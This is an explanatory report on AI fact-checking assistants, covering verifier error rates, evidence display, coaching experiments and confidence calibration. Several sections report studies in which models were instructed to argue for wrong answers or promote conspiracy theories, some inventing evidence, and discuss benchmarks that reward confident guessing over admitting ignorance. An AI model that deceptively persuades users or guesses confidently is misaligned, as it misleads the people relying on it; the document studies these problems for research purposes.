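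GPT-5.1 was probably more accurate in this experiment than assistants are in ordinary use. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, and the chatbots had instructions to consult such sites, so they could often look up the answer. These sites would have helped less in the first hours of a news event. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models with reasoning and web search on about 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated, and concluded that the models still needed selected background material.

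The effect of an inconclusive answer remains unclear. In both studies by He and colleagues, an answer of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, whereas ChatGPT's uncertainty had raised belief in them. For true headlines, the "unverifiable" answer lowered trust in one study and slightly raised it in the other.

### How users inherit a verifier's errors

A user who accepts every verdict makes the same mistakes as the verifier. The share of true items the user accepts (H) equals 100% minus the verifier's false-alarm rate, and the share of false items the user accepts (F) equals its miss rate, the share of false items it calls true. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that, of the posts that Community Notes deemed misleading, Grok and Perplexity called between 21% and 28% true. If the notes were right, someone who followed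 either assistant would believe about a quarter of those posts.

Most people follow only some verdicts. If they follow a share r of them, whether right or wrong, and otherwise keep their own opinion, then:

- new H = (1 − r) × old H + r × (1 − false-alarm rate)
- new F = (1 − r) × old F + r × miss rate

Belief in true news therefore falls whenever the verifier labels a larger share of true items as false than the user was already rejecting. The value of r affects only how far it falls.

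This can happen even if the verifier is more accurate than the user. Suppose a user accepts 80% of true items and 40% of false ones. The verifier raises false alarms on 30% of true items but misses only 5% of false ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Judging alone | Following half the verdicts | Following every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True items accepted (H) | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| False items accepted (F) | 40% | 22.5% | 5% |
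| Discernment (d′) | 1.09 | 1.43 | 2.17 |
| Correct judgments per 100 items, 50 of them true | 70 | 76.3 | 82.5 |
| Correct judgments per 100 items, 90 of them true | 78 | 75.3 | 72.5 |

A user who follows every verdict doubles their discernment but believes fewer true things. This is a good trade when half of the items are true, as may be the case for the posts people ask Grok about, but not when more than about 78% are true, as may be the case if a platform puts verdicts on everything.

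An upgrade can have the same effect. Suppose the old version of an assistant labeled 10% of true items false and missed half of the false ones, and the new version is the verifier in the table. On a test with equal numbers of true and false items, accuracy rises from 70% to 82.5%, but belief in true news among people who follow every verdict falls from 90% to 70%. The accuracy figure alone would make this look like an improvement, so developers need to report the two error rates separately.

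People who judge headlines alone make different mistakes, so they can sometimes correct each other. But He and colleagues found that their chatbots gave highly consistent verdicts on the same headline, so when a chatbot was wrong, it tended to be wrong for everyone who asked.

### Assistants that argue for the wrong answer

Some researchers have made the assistant wrong on purpose to see how much of its influence depends on being right. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read feedback from GPT-3, and rated them again. About half of the feedback was deceptive. A wrong verdict without an explanation lowered belief in true headlines by 1.7 points and raised belief in false ones by 0.7. Adding an explanation moved belief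 a further 0.7 and 0.3 points in the wrong direction, respectively.

Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did. That may be partly because people who already lean toward the right answer have less room to move toward it than away from it. The researchers had also selected the more coherent explanations, so the result describes good deceptions rather than typical ones. (One of the paper's examples of a deceptive explanation is actually correct. It tells people that an aircraft's black box is bright orange, which it is. That item came from a separate set of trivia questions, not the headlines.)

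Paying people for right answers didn't protect them from being misled either. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants a two-choice quiz and warned them that their chat partner's input might not be helpful. People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders, who were also paid for success, raised or lowered accuracy by 7.8 points.

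Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether conspiracy dialogues can raise belief as well as lower it. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. Nearly all of the theories were false. Standard GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against the theories and raised it by 11.9 points when it argued for them. A version without safeguards had about the same effects.

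Participants' opinions of the assistant would not have helped them notice that it was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments for a conspiracy theory as stronger than its arguments against one, and their trust in AI rose more after the misleading conversations than after the honest ones. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments, the honest assistant got slightly better ratings.

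### Whether correct persuasion counts as calibrated trust

If GPT-4o persuades someone to drop a false belief, they end up closer to the truth. But if they would have believed the opposite just as readily, their trust didn't depend on whether the assistant was right. Their level of trust may be suitable if the assistant is usually right, but it has poor resolution in Lee and See's sense, and it doesn't protect them if a developer changes the assistant's instructions.

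A defender of verdicts can reply that true evidence persuades better than false evidence, which gives an honest assistant an advantage over a dishonest one. The *Just the Facts* experiments support part of this argument, that evidence is what persuades people. When Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade people without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. Neither telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds nor presenting the conversation as a debate made a clear difference. People with little trust in AI still changed their minds, though somewhat less. But invented facts can look just like real ones, so these results don't show that people respond to whether the evidence is true.

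The quiz offers better support. Without help, people got 29.8% of answers wrong, and honest persuasion by Claude cut that by 12.2 points, or about 41%. Deceptive persuasion cut the share of right answers, which was 70.2% without help, by 15.1 points, or about 22%. Arguments for right answers were therefore about twice as effective, relative to the number of answers they could change. Liu and colleagues also found that people became less willing to follow Claude's wrong advice over the ten questions, with no clear decline for its right advice. Many of the questions were trivia, and people who knew the answer could tell when Claude was wrong, but they can't use what they know in the same way to check a video from a place they have never been.

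Arguing for the truth was a much bigger advantage when the assistant had to be accurate. In one of the experiments led by Costello and Pelrine, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but its arguments for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to present accurate facts.

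Accurate claims can still mislead. Even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting conspiracy theories raised belief in those theories by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment, because the model could choose suggestive facts and leave out their context. An assistant that checks each sentence for accuracy therefore also has to check whether its selection of facts supports the conclusion.

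The reply is partly right, but most of the protection comes from how developers build the assistant rather than from users' ability to spot bad evidence. In the last of the four experiments, the researchers allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted the conspiracy theory when told to, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

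Corrections can repair much of the damage. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to below its level before the misleading conversation. But Costello and colleagues gave this correction immediately and told participants that the AI had misled them. An assistant that detects its mistake a week later would have to find the users it misled and get them to read the correction.

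## Experiments on assistants that show evidence, explain doubt or coach

An assistant can show its evidence, explain its doubts, or coach users to work out the answer themselves, instead of only giving a verdict such as "false". All three take users longer than reading a verdict, and people often don't have the time or won't spend it.

### How an assistant finds and displays evidence

Most assistants find evidence through retrieval, in which software splits documents into passages and scores each one for relevance to the claim. An older formula, BM25, scores a passage higher the more words it shares with the claim, and gives rare words the most weight. Newer retrievers use a neural network to turn the claim and the passages into lists of numbers, so that a passage about a "doctor" can match a claim about a "physician". A language model then writes an answer based on the best-scoring passages.

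Retrieval can miss evidence that a reader needs to check a claim. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) retrieved ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each of 200 claims. The paragraphs contained every sentence needed to check the claim only 81.5% of the time, and a reader can't tell from them what is missing.

The assistant can quote the passages or summarise them. A quotation has the advantage that a simple program can confirm that the words appear in the source, though not that they mean the same thing in context. Links for each claim go further. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, describe a tool for researchers that works as follows:

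1. A language model splits each source paper into separate claims and the evidence for them.
2. When a user asks a question, the tool splits the model's answer into claims too.
3. It looks for a claim in the papers that matches each claim in the answer.
4. It shows which claims in the answer have support, and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out.

The last step can reveal omissions, which an ordinary citation can't. But in tests on two sets of scientific texts, the tool's method of extracting claims found 62% of the reference claims in one and 88% in the other. A sound statement may therefore look unsupported because the tool missed the matching claim in the paper.

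### Citations that nobody opens

A citation can make an answer more convincing even if nobody reads the source. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Sources generally made people more confident in their answers, except when they opened a link and found it was broken or irrelevant.

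When ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, participants still gave that answer in 9 of 13 cases. Checking sources helped but didn't always prevent this. One participant accepted a wrong answer about doubling grains of rice across a Go board, then checked the sources and realised that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. Across the whole study, people checked sources 30 times and still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer in four of those cases.

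In a larger experiment, Kim and colleagues gave people eight factual questions and a fictional assistant's answers, half of which were wrong. Adding an explanation made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Adding sources made them follow wrong answers less often, although participants opened a source only 22–28% of the time. The researchers had vetted the sources, so anyone who opened one could find the error. In everyday use, a link may lead to a page that doesn't support the answer, and people who don't open it may trust the answer more than they should.

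### Evidence placed beside the answer

People open far more evidence when it takes less effort. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking sites. Half the verdicts were wrong. Two evidence documents were one click away on the same screen, and participants could use the verdict or do more research. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

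Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents contributed to this difference. Participants who chose more research also didn't necessarily spot an error. The session took half an hour on average, or nearly four minutes per claim including instructions and questionnaires.

Warren and colleagues removed the publishers' names so that familiar brands wouldn't influence participants. Participants missed having the names, and some looked for other signs of reliability, such as whether a document contained statistics. Statistics are a poor guide to reliability because anyone can make up a number, so an assistant should name the publisher next to each passage.

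Evidence can also replace the verdict. In *Fake News and True News Assessment*, Baiyere, Bauer and colleagues (2025) use the term "discursive evidence" for information that helps a reader judge a claim without telling them whether it is true. Some participants saw summaries from the fact-checking site PolitiFact with the final rating removed, and others saw raw search results. The study involved more than 1,000 people and 22 claims, according to Smith School of Business' *Can This New Way to Fight Misinformation Work?*. The article reports that clear, relevant evidence improved accuracy by six to seven percentage points. It helped with true and false claims, including those that went against people's politics.

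Weaker evidence acted more like a general warning. Baiyere and colleagues found that it could shift belief in one direction, which improved judgments of either true or false claims but worsened judgments of the other kind. Irrelevant items made people worse at recognising true claims, so an assistant that adds loosely related links to look thorough may do harm. The PolitiFact result is also limited because a fact-checker's summary often makes the verdict obvious even without the rating.

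Raw search results worked almost as well as the summaries when participants had first unscrambled words about truth and lies, an exercise meant to put them in a critical frame of mind. Psychologists have often failed to replicate the effects of such exercises, so designers shouldn't depend on this one yet.

### Passages compared with explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared ways of helping people check an AI's work. Their 162 participants judged 15 answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, a second saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read an explanation written by a language model.

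| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted (H) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.35 | −0.07 | −1.15 |

The last four rows are approximate. They follow from each group's average accuracy and acceptance rate if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

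The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but the groups made very different mistakes. People who read explanations accepted most of the wrong answers and almost all of the right ones. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as the other groups did, but were much more inclined to accept answers overall. They also trusted the AI more, at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people who had the whole article.

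The best kind of help therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the same acceptance rates, if 10% of the answers were wrong, readers of explanations would judge about 92% correctly, compared with 89% for readers of the whole article and 84% for readers of the paragraphs. If half were wrong, readers of explanations would judge 69% correctly, compared with about 82% for the other two groups.

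Both kinds of help had flaws that a designer could avoid. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. The result is best read as evidence against explainers that defend whatever answer they are given, and an honest checker might do better. The search for paragraphs included the AI's answer in its query, so when the answer was wrong, the search returned paragraphs that resembled it, not necessarily ones that would correct it.

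### Less trust but the same reliance

Evidence can also make people trust a model less without changing how much they rely on it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked 26 NASA researchers to edit two 300-word drafts written by a language model. Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary links to source passages for the other. Trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary links, a standardized difference of 0.44. Reliance, measured from 0 to 1 by how much of the draft people left unchanged, did not clearly differ (0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with links).

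Time pressure probably explains part of this. The researchers had about 20 minutes per draft, and more than half mentioned the time limit. "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint," one wrote. They also found PaperTrail harder to use than the links. Lee and See describe this gap between trust and reliance.

Neither result was clearly good or bad. Counting edits doesn't show whether people fixed real errors, and someone who checked a sound paragraph would rightly leave it alone. The drop in trust improved calibration only if people had trusted the model too much before.

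### Explaining doubt

If an assistant explains only why its answer is right, the explanation can persuade people just as well when the answer is wrong. Si and colleagues showed this with ChatGPT 3.5 and 80 people. Each person judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Half of the claims were true. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly.

| | Claim only | Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | ChatGPT's explanation |
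|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Minutes per claim, with help | – | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Explanations saved a minute and a half per claim at no cost to overall accuracy. But when ChatGPT was wrong, its readers did worse than people with no help at all. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they didn't notice any difference. (The comparison is between right and wrong explanations, so it doesn't show whether people did better on true claims or false ones.)

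At these rates, readers of explanations are right more often than readers of paragraphs whenever the model is right about more than 70% of claims. Current models are far more accurate than ChatGPT 3.5 on questions like these. With a model that was right 95% of the time, readers of explanations would be right about 84% of the time and readers of paragraphs about 78%. But the explanations would still mislead people about most of the model's errors. A better model's wrong explanations might also be more convincing, making its errors harder to catch.

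Si and colleagues tried to reduce this overreliance by having ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim and showing people both arguments. People were misled less often, but their overall accuracy was no better than with the paragraphs alone. Adding ChatGPT's ordinary explanation to the paragraphs didn't improve accuracy either.

The obvious weakness of arguing both sides is that the model has to write a case for the wrong one. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by saying that people had proposed further missions, so more than one spacecraft must have visited, and that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13". A careful reader would notice that these arguments are wrong, but on a less familiar subject the same format could make a settled question look open.

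Another approach is to explain where the evidence conflicts. Warren and colleagues showed one group explanations of the AI's uncertainty that pointed out passages that agreed or disagreed with the claim. A second group read explanations of the verdict, and a third read only the verdict and a certainty score.

| | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
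| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% |

The differences between groups could easily be due to chance. If they are real, explaining uncertainty made people use wrong verdicts less, and reduced their use of correct ones somewhat less, which would be a small gain. Both kinds of explanation also saved some reading. Of the people given no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who read explanations of the verdict and 55% of those who read about the AI's uncertainty.

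Some of the explanations of uncertainty were hard to follow, which may be why they didn't help more. For example, one claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. One reason the AI gave for doubt was that the evidence and the claim used similar phrases about energy. The explanation of the verdict was much more useful, because it said that the claim came from a misquotation and that, according to the original passage, a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less.

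Doubt seems most useful when it gives people something specific to look up. One participant in the smaller study by Kim and colleagues asked whether Tesla introduced its first car before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and then to 2006. The participant noticed the contradiction, asked about individual facts over three more rounds, and got the right answer. An assistant could point out such a conflict itself, for example by saying that two sources give different years and that the answer depends on which is correct.

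### Coaching and lateral reading

Coaching is meant to help users judge later claims without the assistant. Many coaching methods draw on lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about its source. Professional fact-checkers do this instead of studying the page for signs of reliability. Someone checking the Netanyahu café video this way would look for the café's own pictures before examining the video's pixels.

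*Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* found that encouraging people to search online raised their belief in both true news and false or misleading news, but giving them the full article and information about its source helped them tell the two apart. One likely reason for the difference is that searching with a false story's own words can bring up more pages that repeat it.

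An assistant could suggest better questions, but models aren't yet good at this. Zhang (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness*, tested how well systems covered the questions that experts thought a careful reader should ask about a news article. The best system covered only about a third of them on average, weighted by importance. Finding documents was a smaller problem once the system had a good question. A coach may therefore find excellent sources for a question that doesn't matter much.

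#### A month of conversations with a chatbot

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn from being corrected. Over a month, 67 people attended three sessions of about 40 minutes each. In each session they judged four news items, two real and two fake, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. The chatbot argued for the correct answer, and the researchers had removed items that it misclassified.

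The conversations raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. However, accuracy on new items judged without the chatbot was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was on fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Participants were therefore accepting more fake news but about as much real news as before, which is a loss of discernment and the opposite of blanket skepticism.

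The study had no comparison group that worked without AI, so the chatbot may not have caused the decline. People may have made less effort by the third session. Conner-Simons, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, describes the decline as a drop from people's level before the study, but the researchers compared tests taken after the first and last conversations. The study is better evidence that the conversations failed to teach people than that they did harm.

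People also judged their own progress poorly. Over the month, 18 of the 67 became more convinced that the AI was teaching them, while the group's unaided accuracy fell.

People may learn more when a chatbot asks questions than when it gives answers. When the chatbot asked more guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) but better on fake items afterwards (0.29). Rani and colleagues examined many conversational strategies, so a few correlations of this size could arise by chance. Danry told Conner-Simons that the choice between telling and asking was "very much a trade-off between speed and effort".

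#### The Althea experiment

A larger experiment compared AI help with unaided checking. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, built a fact-checking assistant of that name and tested it with 961 Americans in four groups:

- Summary: Althea gave a verdict with its supporting sources.
- Exploratory: users chose how to investigate, for example by looking into the source or reading the best arguments on each side, and gave a provisional judgment along the way.
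- Self-search: people checked the claim themselves, with any websites or tools they would normally use.
- Control: people read unrelated news.

| | Accuracy right after the task | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 84% | 61% |
| Exploratory | 84% | 59% |
| Self-search | 73% | 77% |
| Control | 59% | 61% |

Both versions of Althea helped users a great deal at first. Ten days later, when users judged new claims without it, they did no better than people who had only read unrelated news. They had also forgotten much of what Althea told them. Accuracy on the original claims fell from 85% to 58% in the Summary group and from 84% to 58% in the Exploratory group. Their confidence fell too, so they didn't remain sure of answers they now got wrong.

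The advantage of searching alone is less certain. Churina and colleagues added the group that searched alone later, rather than randomly assigning people to it along with the other groups. Only 46% of its members returned for the second test, compared with 67% of the control group, and those who returned may have been more capable or motivated. But dropout probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the group had returned at the control group's rate, the additional people would have had to score about 28% on average to erase the advantage, which is worse than guessing among the three possible answers.

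Nobody recorded which websites the self-searchers used. If some of them looked up the new claims during the second test, they would have scored well without getting better at judging claims unaided, though looking claims up is also a useful habit. The accuracy scores also combine true, false and mixed claims, so they can't show whether people got better at judging both the true and the false ones.

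Participants also gave the second self-search session the lowest rating, 3.5 out of 5, while every other group of sessions scored at least 4.4. In earlier interviews with eight people, many gave up within five minutes when checking a claim unaided. One of them said Althea's full process took much longer than using Google, so guidance doesn't necessarily make checking quick.

### Whether users should have to check

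Some users have to check what an assistant tells them. Irons and colleagues note that policies in law, research and healthcare increasingly make people responsible for the accuracy of the AI output they use. A lawyer who files a case invented by a chatbot, for example, is responsible for the error. Users may also be the last people able to catch an error before someone acts on it. The high rate at which people opened documents in the study by Warren and colleagues suggests that many users will check if it is easy to do so.

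An assistant for everyday use will fail most people if it works only when they check everything. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies people opened links only 10–28% of the time, and about 7% of the time for some health questions. At the speeds Si and colleagues measured, someone who looked into 20 claims a day would spend half an hour longer reading paragraphs than explanations, and would be no more accurate overall. Even NASA researchers, most of them with advanced degrees, mostly left the model's drafts alone when time was short.

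It is more reasonable to ask people to check a few things that matter. The assistant can put the decisive passage beside the answer, name the passage's publisher, and point out the fact the answer depends on. It can also let users report what they find. A chatbot tends to make the same mistake for everyone who asks, so one person's careful check could correct it for many others. People who want to learn to judge claims themselves need something different, perhaps a practice mode that withholds the answer until they have searched.

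The figures from Si and colleagues suggest that if an assistant could identify every claim it was about to get wrong, and showed paragraphs for those and explanations for the rest, accuracy would be about 80% and the average claim would take 1.3 minutes. Accuracy was 73% with paragraphs alone and 74% with explanations alone. No assistant can identify all its errors, so the real gain depends on how well it identifies its doubtful answers.

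## Tests of whether models' stated confidence matches the evidence

An assistant can flag its doubtful answers only if its confidence drops when it is more likely to be wrong. Researchers can test this without studying how users react to expressed doubt. They ask a model questions with known answers, have it state the probability that each of its answers is correct, and compare those probabilities with the results.

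### Calibration and the Brier score

A verifier's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Of all the clips it rates as 90% likely to be fake, nine in ten should be fake. Testing this requires many clips, because a single clip can't show whether 90% was the right probability.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a clip is fake and the outcome, which is 1 if the clip is fake and 0 if it is authentic. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

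Suppose only 60% of the clips that a verifier calls "90% fake" prove fake. Each fake contributes (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each authentic clip contributes 0.9², or 0.81. The expected score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If the verifier had called the same clips "60% fake", it would have been 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. In general, if p is the stated probability and q is the share that prove fake:

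- expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is the penalty for miscalibration, which is 0.09 in the example. It is zero only when p equals q, so neither exaggerating nor hedging can improve the expected score. The first term shrinks when the verifier sorts clips into groups that are nearly all fake or nearly all authentic. If half of all clips are fake, a verifier that answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but useless, and scores 0.25. A verifier that splits the clips into a group that is 90% fake and a group that is 10% fake, and answers "90%" and "10%" accordingly, scores 0.09.

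Average calibration can also hide a bias toward doubt. Suppose a verifier reports 80% confidence in every verdict, but is correct for 65% of the clips it calls fake and 95% of those it calls authentic. If it gives equal numbers of each verdict, it is right 80% of the time and looks calibrated, even though it is overconfident when it calls a clip fake and underconfident when it calls one authentic. Calibration, like error rates, therefore needs a separate test for each kind of verdict.

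### How confident models are, and how often they are right

On average, models have been too confident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time.

The average combines overconfidence on difficult logic puzzles with underconfidence on easy science questions. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state the probability that the guess was correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true probability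 was under 10%.

The effect can occur without vanity if confidence follows difficulty only loosely, because confidence then falls less than accuracy on hard questions and rises less on easy ones. An assistant that checks evidence may therefore be most overconfident about new clips from a breaking story, when users have the least other evidence.

On the lifespan questions, confidence matched accuracy much more closely in models that reason at length before answering. These models had an average confidence of 53.5% and an average score of 54.2%, while the ordinary chat models had an average confidence of 66.5% and an average score of 52.8%.

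Newer models vary widely in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence, with lower scores being better. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would score about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among the newest Google models in the test. A developer who switches to a cheaper model could lose much of the calibration without noticing, because the answers would sound just as fluent.

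Even a strong model can badly misjudge its chances of solving unfamiliar problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open mathematical problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. For the 87 problems left after exclusions, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%.

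| Forecast chance of solving | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351. Forecasting 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09. Part of the gap may come from how the problems were selected, since a list of the problems that look most solvable will include many that only look solvable.

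The forecasts were still informative as a ranking. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Several of the nine solutions shared a method, so that figure is less certain than it looks. A developer can correct numbers like these by recording how often the predictions prove right. If clips that a verifier calls "85% fake" have proved fake 40% of the time, the developer can display 40% instead. But because of the hard-easy effect, a correction based on old rumours may be wrong for breaking news.

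According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models asked simply for a percentage report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Correcting these percentages doesn't help, because they hardly vary. The probabilities a model computes for each possible next word separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better. An assistant's developer may have access to those probabilities even if its users don't, and could base the displayed confidence on them.

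### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame much of models' overconfidence on how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know", so guessing has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

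Their alternative is to choose a confidence threshold, t, state it in the instructions, and score as follows:

- correct answer: 1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t)

A model that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2 there, but its formula gives 3.)

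Suppose two assistants each check 100 true-or-false claims. The cautious one answers 60, gets 54 right, and declines the rest. The guesser gives the same 60 answers and flips a coin for the other 40, getting 20 right and 20 wrong.

| Scoring | Cautious assistant | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 54 | 74 |
| t = 0.5 (an error costs 1) | 48 | 48 |
| t = 0.75 (an error costs 3) | 36 | −4 |
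| t = 0.9 (an error costs 9) | 0 | −160 |

The guesser scores much higher on accuracy, although its extra answers are worthless. A coin flip averages zero points at t = 0.5, and at t = 0.9 so does even the cautious assistant, which is right 90% of the time when it answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best. They also point out that web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises a model's expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

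The mathematics is sound, but the paper by Kalai and colleagues argues from incentives and doesn't test whether a model trained under the new scoring guesses less. The paper does reprint OpenAI charts that offer some indirect support. They show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text, and less so after the later training that made it an assistant.

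The scoring rule also treats all errors alike. For a verifier, wrongly dismissing an authentic evacuation video could be far worse than wrongly accepting a fake celebrity clip. A designer could require more confidence before the assistant calls an evacuation video fake, or before it calls something authentic when the user is about to send money.

### Abstaining when evidence is missing

A good test of abstention needs questions that the available evidence can't settle. ConfidenceBench has 50 of these, including one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026. Models mostly gave 25% confidence, the right figure for a pure guess among four options, though they picked the correct option more often than that. This is reassuring, but the four-option format makes 25% an obvious default, and a question about an unsourced video has no such default.

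Counting refusals would have been misleading, because a refusal is evidence of calibration only if it depends on what the model knows. Most refusals were to questions about the exact wording of famous books, which many models declined to answer for copyright reasons.

Longer reasoning may help models less with declining unanswerable questions than with stating probabilities. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite an earlier finding from the AbstentionBench benchmark that training models to reason can make them worse at declining such questions. The two findings are compatible because a model can learn to give a guess a suitably low probability and still put the guess first, where a hurried reader will see it.

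Some fact-checking tools are designed not to give a verdict on every claim. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* describes a WhatsApp bot from the Nigerian organisation behind the fact-checking project Dubawa. The bot compares claims with articles from reputable media and tells the user when there is insufficient evidence. Journalists can then investigate. Dorsaf Sallami, a researcher in Montreal, is training a model to ask a question when a claim is ambiguous. "Mark Carney is prime minister" is true in Canada and false elsewhere, so asking which country the user means is better than giving a verdict or refusing to answer.

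Abstention can become another kind of blanket skepticism, because an assistant can avoid all errors by never answering. A test should therefore also include questions that the evidence settles, and count how often the assistant declines to answer them.

### Whether a source supports the claim

A model also expresses confidence when it cites a source, since it is telling the reader that the evidence exists and where to find it. To test citations, a researcher can split an answer into claims, as PaperTrail does, and compare each claim with its cited passage. The researcher can then measure the share of claims that have support and the share of citations that provide it. If an answer makes ten claims and four of them have one sound citation each, it scores 40% on the first measure and 100% on the second. Reporting only the second would reward an assistant for leaving most of its claims without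 a source.

A source can be genuine and correct but establish something slightly different from the claim it is cited for. Khaitan and colleagues met this problem even though a computer had checked every proof. Two of the model's answers solved the problems as written but not the ones the mathematicians had meant to ask, because the written versions left out conditions.

The researchers checked whether each formal statement matched the intended one by having a model translate it back into literal English, with instructions to keep any discrepancy rather than fix it. A separate model then compared the translation with the original problem and listed differences, such as a missing condition or a changed conclusion. This procedure found two errors in an earlier draft.

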